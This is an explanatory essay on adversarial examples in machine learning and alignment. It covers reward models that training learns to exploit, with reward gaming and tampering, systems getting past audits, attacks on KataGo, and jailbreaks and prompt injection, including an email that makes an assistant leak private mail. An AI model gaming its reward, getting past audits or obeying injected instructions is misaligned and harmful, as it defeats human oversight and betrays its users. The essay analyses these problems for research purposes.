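Ziegler and colleagues used their classifier only as a filter and never trained the story generator to get past it. Developers who train language models from human feedback do something much closer to that. People rate the model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to raise the predicted rating. The main alignment argument about adversarial examples concerns this arrangement:

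1. One learned model scores the outputs of another.
2. Training pushes the second model towards outputs with higher scores.
3. The scoring model, like other learned models, gives high scores to some bad outputs.
4. Training therefore tends to find those bad outputs.

Suppose the scoring model is right about all but one of a million possible answers, and it gives that one, which is worthless, the highest score. A test on 1,000 random answers has a one in a thousand chance of including the bad answer, but a complete search for the highest score always finds it. Real training searches far less thoroughly, so the fourth step is only a tendency. It depends on how strongly training optimizes for the score and how easily the model being trained can reach the bad answers.

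*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already stated the third premise, citing Szegedy's paper. It distinguishes "reward gaming", in which an agent exploits a mistaken reward, from "reward tampering", in which the agent bypasses or changes the reward model. Better reward models could solve gaming in principle, but the paper says that uncertainty about whether they can in practice is possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach.

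Some direct evidence supports the argument. FAR AI notes that reward models for language models still give high scores to gibberish, even when developers keep updating them. Developers therefore add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. In image classification, adversarial training made some networks stable in a tiny region around each image. This defeated the usual attacks but did not make the networks much more robust, since images made to fool a different network still fooled them.

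FAR AI generalised the argument by separating a main system, which acts in the world, from the helper systems that train or check it. It then ranked alignment methods using subjective ratings of the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helpers.

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI helps people judge work that is too hard for them alone | Medium | High | High |
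| Imitation learning: the system copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification: a system learns to copy the joint work of many copies of a helper | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing: a helper tests or inspects the system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The table shows that the problem does not affect all of machine learning equally. A system that learns by imitation gains nothing from fooling a judge, because its training rewards only a close match to the demonstrations, but its performance levels off at roughly human level. Auditing is fairly safe if it happens once, at the end. It becomes riskier if developers respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and trying again, since the system then gets several chances to get past the audit.

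Some alignment researchers object that even reinforcement learning needs less robustness than this, because a reward model has to be right only about the outputs the main system currently produces. If people keep rating fresh outputs, they will see the errors that training has begun to exploit and can correct them. A fragile reward model then requires more ratings but does not make the system unsafe. FAR AI accepts that continual correction helps, but fears the main system may find flaws faster than people can fix them. The disagreement depends on how widely each correction generalises. People can keep up if one rating fixes a whole family of errors, but the reward model saves hardly any work if every error needs its own rating.

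A related dispute concerns agents that use learned values to choose plans. On one view, an agent with roughly the right values might be able to find plans that it would wrongly rate highly, but it has no reason to look for them, just as a sensible person doesn't hire someone to devise the most convincing plan imaginable and then follow it. The opposing view is that choosing the highest-rated plan from a great many is already a search for such errors. Both views could be right about different designs, depending on how the agent generates its plans.

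All of this assumes that people's own judgements are correct. In 2018 Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, suggested that human values might have adversarial examples too, perhaps in the form of arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Cults and conspiracy theories might be cases in which people have already exploited others this way. Intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but sometimes both go wrong in the same direction. One reply is that human reasoning has coped well with conditions very unlike those in which people evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data. This is the loosest use of the term, because there is no agreed right answer about values by which to identify a mistake.

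In March 2023, FAR AI gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before the arrival of transformative AI (AI that greatly changes the economy), a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. By "solved" it meant only that nobody could practically exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. The 20% figure was low because progress had been limited over the previous decade. For the 45% figure, FAR AI assumed that the problem would attract much more money and automated research once much of the economy depended on vulnerable systems. It gave a 35% chance of no solution because attacks might keep improving as fast as defences.

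### Adversarial policies and the game of Go

FAR AI conceded that greater capability often improves robustness, and that many adversarial examples look like plain incompetence. The flaw may therefore disappear as AI becomes more capable, but games provide the best evidence against relying on this.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies*, made small changes to the raw input of game-playing agents. The changes were too slight to interfere with human perception, but they significantly reduced performance whatever the task or training method. In one demonstration, an agent playing the video game Pong moved its paddle down when it should have moved it up. These inputs are still adversarial examples in the narrow sense, except that they cause a wrong move instead of a wrong label.

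In 2019, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained an opponent to make an agent fail, instead of tampering with the agent's view. Such an opponent follows an adversarial policy, a learned way of acting that makes another agent perform badly. It can affect its victim only by acting in the environment they share. The victims were simulated humanoids that played below human level, so they may have lost only because they weren't very good.

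Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested that possibility in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained an adversary, starting from a random network, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could query that network freely but had no access to its weights. Training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones that searched further ahead.

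The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

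The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign that they had found a specific weakness in KataGo, not just trained a better player. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

The ring is an adversarial example only in the broad sense, because every move in these games is legal and there is no original input to alter. Other researchers had added two stones to a position, which is closer to the narrow sense, and made KataGo play poorly when it searched very little. Wang and colleagues objected that an attacker who can force moves on an opponent has easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Gilmer and colleagues had made much the same objection to attacks on stop signs.

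Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions based on the ring attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They did this because KataGo's convolutional network might have learned to judge groups of stones too locally. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives search in visits, a measure of how much the defended program looks ahead before each move.

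| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with newer attacks added, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Elongated ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
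| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The 81% attack won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Defending against one fixed attack also took little compute, and in the nine-round contest the attacker used 18 times as much compute as the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work.

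A different network design may also help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested two networks against the ring adversary for 720 games each. The attack succeeded less often against the network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers than against the purely convolutional one, though Tseng and colleagues note that the mixed design is still vulnerable.

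These results are strong evidence against the hope that capability alone will fix the problem, because Go should be an easy case. The rules allow few kinds of move, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so becoming harder to exploit need not conflict with playing well. The results don't settle what will happen with more general systems, but they bear on the dispute about correcting reward models, since a frozen KataGo is in much the same position as a reward model that nobody updates. Over the nine rounds, KataGo learned to handle each ring and then lost to the next, although to people the rings looked much alike and were about equally easy to answer.

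## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the narrow sense today, 2023 to 2026

Developers trained early chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and users soon found prompts that got round the refusals. Most of the evidence for these failures was anecdotal. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues set out to study them systematically, by treating them as adversarial examples, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023).

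They described an adversarial example as an input that an adversary designs to make a neural network do something incorrect, which is close to the broad definition of 2017. A chatbot has no fixed list of labels to confuse, so they counted harmful output as the mistake. Let Gen(X) be the text that a model writes in response to an input X, and let isToxic be a test for text that the model should never write. An attack succeeds if

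isToxic(Gen(X)) = true

This condition refers to neither an original input nor the size of a change. They admitted that the test was extremely simple, since it only looked for words from a list.

Their usage wasn't entirely consistent. They contrasted their own inputs, which came from a search algorithm and often made no sense, with "social-engineering" attacks, in which a person tricks the model. But they also used "adversarial example" for the prompts people write to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot.

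In one test, Carlini and colleagues let two existing automated attacks change up to 30 tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. The better attack got GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, to produce the chosen toxic text in up to 84% of cases. Against Vicuna, which had safety training, it succeeded in at most 8%. But the attacks also failed in cases where the researchers knew that a working input existed, so a failed search was poor evidence that a model was safe. Models that also accept images were easy to attack through the image. Those attacks fall between the two senses of the term, because they alter an image but produce forbidden text instead of a wrong label.

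### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, so the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that the model reads, making it act against its user's wishes. For example, someone might email a person whose AI assistant handles their messages and include instructions that make the assistant pass on private correspondence. A prompt injection may have to escape the user's notice, which a jailbreak doesn't, because the user writes it.

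*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, defines "prompt injection" more broadly than above, as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt written by someone more trusted, such as an application's designer. A user can therefore carry out a "direct" prompt injection by typing it. Only the report's "indirect" kind, which arrives through a source that the attacker controls, matches the definition above. The previous edition, NIST (2024), defined a jailbreak as an attack that employs prompt injection, but the 2025 edition dropped that link. A message typed by a user may count as a jailbreak, a prompt injection or both, depending on whose definitions are used.

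Prompt injection fits the older idea of an adversarial example better than jailbreaking does. There is usually an original, the email or web page without the added instructions, and the right response to the user's request stays the same after the addition. Jia and Liang's reading-comprehension test worked in much the same way, with a misleading sentence added to a passage. However, prompt injection has no numerical limit on the size of the change.

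### A problem without a norm bound

*Position*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, argues that researchers took on a different and harder problem when they turned to language models. The easiest way to follow its argument is to compare a picture of a cat with a request that a chatbot refuses.

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value in a picture of a cat by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. In a colour image with 150,528 values, each value can take up to 17 settings, so the number of permitted images can have about 185,000 digits. People would normally still see a cat in every one of those images, so the right answer stays "cat". The attacker can use the gradient to guide the search through this large space.

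After a model refuses a request, the user can reword it without limit or write something entirely different. A norm bound makes no sense here, because the new prompt doesn't have to resemble the old one. With a classifier, the right answer depends on the input, so an attacker who swapped a photo of a cat for one of a dog and got the label "dog" would have shown nothing. But instructions for building a bomb are unacceptable whatever the user typed to get them.

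This independence from the input isn't quite complete. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing. *Position* treats such cases as trivial and notes that researchers have no clear standard for which prompts count as valid attacks.

The word "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the output for fixed phrases, and later ones mostly used another language model to judge it. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. They can also be fooled, and a defence that filters outputs the same way the judge does can get a nearly perfect score without being much safer. People without the relevant expertise have trouble too, since they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

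Research on image classifiers managed without a formal definition of "cat" because, as Goodfellow pointed out, the norm bound let researchers keep the original image's label. A jailbreak has no harmless original whose label could carry over, so someone has to judge each answer afresh. The lack of a bound is therefore closely connected to the lack of a definition of success.

Algorithms that follow the gradient found stronger attacks on image classifiers than people did, but *Position* reports that human experts are still better at finding the worst inputs for language models. Text comes in separate units, so an algorithm can't change a word slightly in the direction that the gradient indicates. Harmfulness also isn't a quantity that a program can maximise, so researchers substitute a simpler target, such as the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing to help. These problems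 make defences hard to assess. Mądry and colleagues could train image classifiers against a strong general search, whereas developers of language models mostly train against attacks that are already known.

One good reply to this argument is that preventing jailbreaks should be simpler than classifying images correctly. A classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. *Position* answers that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including pieces that are harmless on their own, so it is hard to define what the model must never say. That seems right for knowledge, but the first reply is stronger for narrower prohibitions.

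The other reply is that the field has moved on from the toy games that Gilmer and colleagues criticised to real attackers. *Position* accepts that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even when nobody can measure it precisely, but asks researchers who want to advance the science to work on smaller, well-defined problems. Prompt injection may be a better source of such problems than jailbreaking because its goal is often clear. For example, researchers can check whether the assistant sent an unauthorised email. However, the attacker can still use any wording.

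### The return of the altered image

Critics in 2018 were less concerned about small changes to images because few people relied on image classifiers. Many people now show pictures to chatbots and believe the answers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) still use "adversarial example" to mean a subtly altered image, and they study how an attacker could use such images against models that process both images and text.

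In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user shows an assistant an altered picture of a medicine and asks whether it is safe during pregnancy. The user sees the real product, which can cause birth defects, but the model misidentifies it and answers yes. They stress that the model hasn't broken any rule. It answers honestly based on its misidentification, and the attacker exploits the user's trust in that honesty. They therefore separate these attacks from jailbreaks and prompt injections, which make the model misbehave.

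| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input | The user | A third party | Often a third party, sometimes the user |
| What goes wrong | The model breaks its developer's rules | The model follows an outsider's instructions | The model misperceives the picture |
| Constraint on the input | None | It may have to escape the user's notice | It has to look right to some observer |

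The distinction matters in practice because training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help if the request looks harmless to the model. Earlier studies also found that images designed as jailbreaks transfer unreliably between models, while images that cause misrecognition transfer consistently. New experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit that pattern. The team made images using publicly available models and a technique from 2016, then tried them on commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make a model mistake one person for another or accept banned images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

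An attack that changes only what a model sees is limited in what it can do. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who controls everything the model sees. If a user asks an honest model with access to the news who died today, even this attacker couldn't get it to name a living celebrity, because no picture would make that the honest answer. A jailbreak or prompt injection has no such limit in principle, since it changes how the model behaves.

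Gilmer and colleagues had found no compelling case of a real attacker who needs an undetectable change. Zhang and colleagues argue that some attackers do need one, because a user who could see that something was wrong with the picture might distrust the answer. Their argument is convincing for false medical advice and slander. It is weaker for their attacks on content filters, where the attacker wants other people to recognise the banned material and would presumably accept visible flaws.

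### Misaligned perception

Zhang and colleagues call a model aligned if it behaves well given what it sees. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead treat faulty perception itself as misalignment. They ask the original question from 2013, which is why almost any image is so close to one that the network gets wrong.

For a class c, such as "cat", they consider every image that the network confidently assigns to it:

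PM = {x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here D is the number of pixel values, p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c, and PM stands for "perceptual manifold". To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust it until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then estimate the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

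(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

An image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values. The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate their argument by comparing 3,060 with 20, which mixes the two measures, but the gap is large on either one. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, the sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension.

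A random point is likely to be close to a set that extends in nearly every direction, just as a random point in a room is usually closer to a sheet hung across it than to a thread. Salvatore and colleagues calculate this for an ellipsoid of dimension d. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For images with D = 3,072 pixel values, this distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d is as large as possible. The average squared distance between two random images is about 512. If the set of images a network labels "cat" behaves similarly, a picture of a dog will have an image labeled "cat" very close to it.

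Most images sampled from these sets look like noise, much like Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images. On the new account, both fooling images and adversarial examples exist because each class includes so many nonsense images that some lie near every real photograph.

Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks with different levels of robustness. As they had predicted, more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay further from those sets as the dimension fell. Even so, the most robust networks had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. A few samples from these networks were recognisable, including a horse and a deer, but only in the lowest-dimensional classes.

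The evidence is suggestive, but the two measurements aren't independent. Every sample starts as random noise, which varies in all directions, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. If the network is easy to fool, the sample barely moves and keeps nearly all of its original variation, so a short distance automatically tends to produce a high dimension. The high dimension isn't an error, because the noise images belong to the set. But the correlation is less surprising than it looks, and it doesn't establish which property causes the other.

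Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that resist small changes also categorize images as people do. They took four image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training with a limit of 4/255 per pixel value. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that the two confidently put in different classes, for example "lion" and "garbage truck". They used an image generator trained on photographs to keep the results from looking like noise. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

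On images aimed at it, each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two classifiers always disagreed, so a person's choice matched exactly one of them and the four scores had to average about 50%. The informative result is that no classifier did much better than the rest. The majority view of the other nine viewers predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, and Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier that matched people's judgements would have scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

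A second comparison avoids this difficulty. Reznik and colleagues showed the same images to 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make them. On average, these classifiers agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers didn't agree with people measurably more often. The images were chosen to divide similarly trained classifiers, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. Ambiguous images can't easily explain the gap, though, because participants agreed with one another much more often than the classifiers agreed with them.

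The two studies are compatible. Salvatore and colleagues argue that robustness requires perception closer to ours, and Reznik and colleagues find that the robustness achieved so far doesn't produce human-like categories. Even perfect robustness within the norm bound would not determine how a model classifies images outside that bound, which include most of the pictures in Reznik's test.

### What the official definitions cover

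Official definitions of "adversarial example" differ. NIST's *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2019 draft, used the narrow sense of a clean example altered by a "small but intentionally worst-case perturbation". The 2024 edition dropped "small" and referred to modified samples that cause misclassification. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues broadened this to "misclassification or misbehavior". *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act refers to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", almost exactly the phrase in OpenAI's 2017 post.

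| Definition | Altered from an original? | Small change? | Failure | Must the input succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Incorrect answer | Yes |
| NIST, 2024 | Yes | Not required | Misclassification | Yes |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Not required | Misclassification or misbehaviour | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Not required | Not required | Mistake | No |

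The 2025 NIST definition falls between the two senses. "Misbehavior" could easily include a chatbot's harmful answer, but "modified" suggests that the input began as something else, and many jailbreaks don't. The rest of the NIST report mostly treats the subjects separately, placing adversarial examples under attacks on predictive AI, such as classifiers, and jailbreaks under generative AI. But to illustrate adversarial text, Vassilev and colleagues describe a disguised request that gets a chatbot to give harmful information. They argue that the model should have treated it like the plain version because the two mean the same thing. This example fits the narrow sense, except that the two inputs are matched by meaning instead of by a norm bound.

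The EU wording uses the broad sense and gives "model evasion" as another name. The requirement applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it calls for measures against such inputs "where appropriate". The same paragraph begins with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Prompt injection easily fits that description. A jailbreak is less clear, because the person typing may be an authorised user, and the model does what that user asked. Whether this counts as a "mistake" depends on whose wishes the model is supposed to follow. Regulators have some time to decide, because amendments adopted in 2026 moved the obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.
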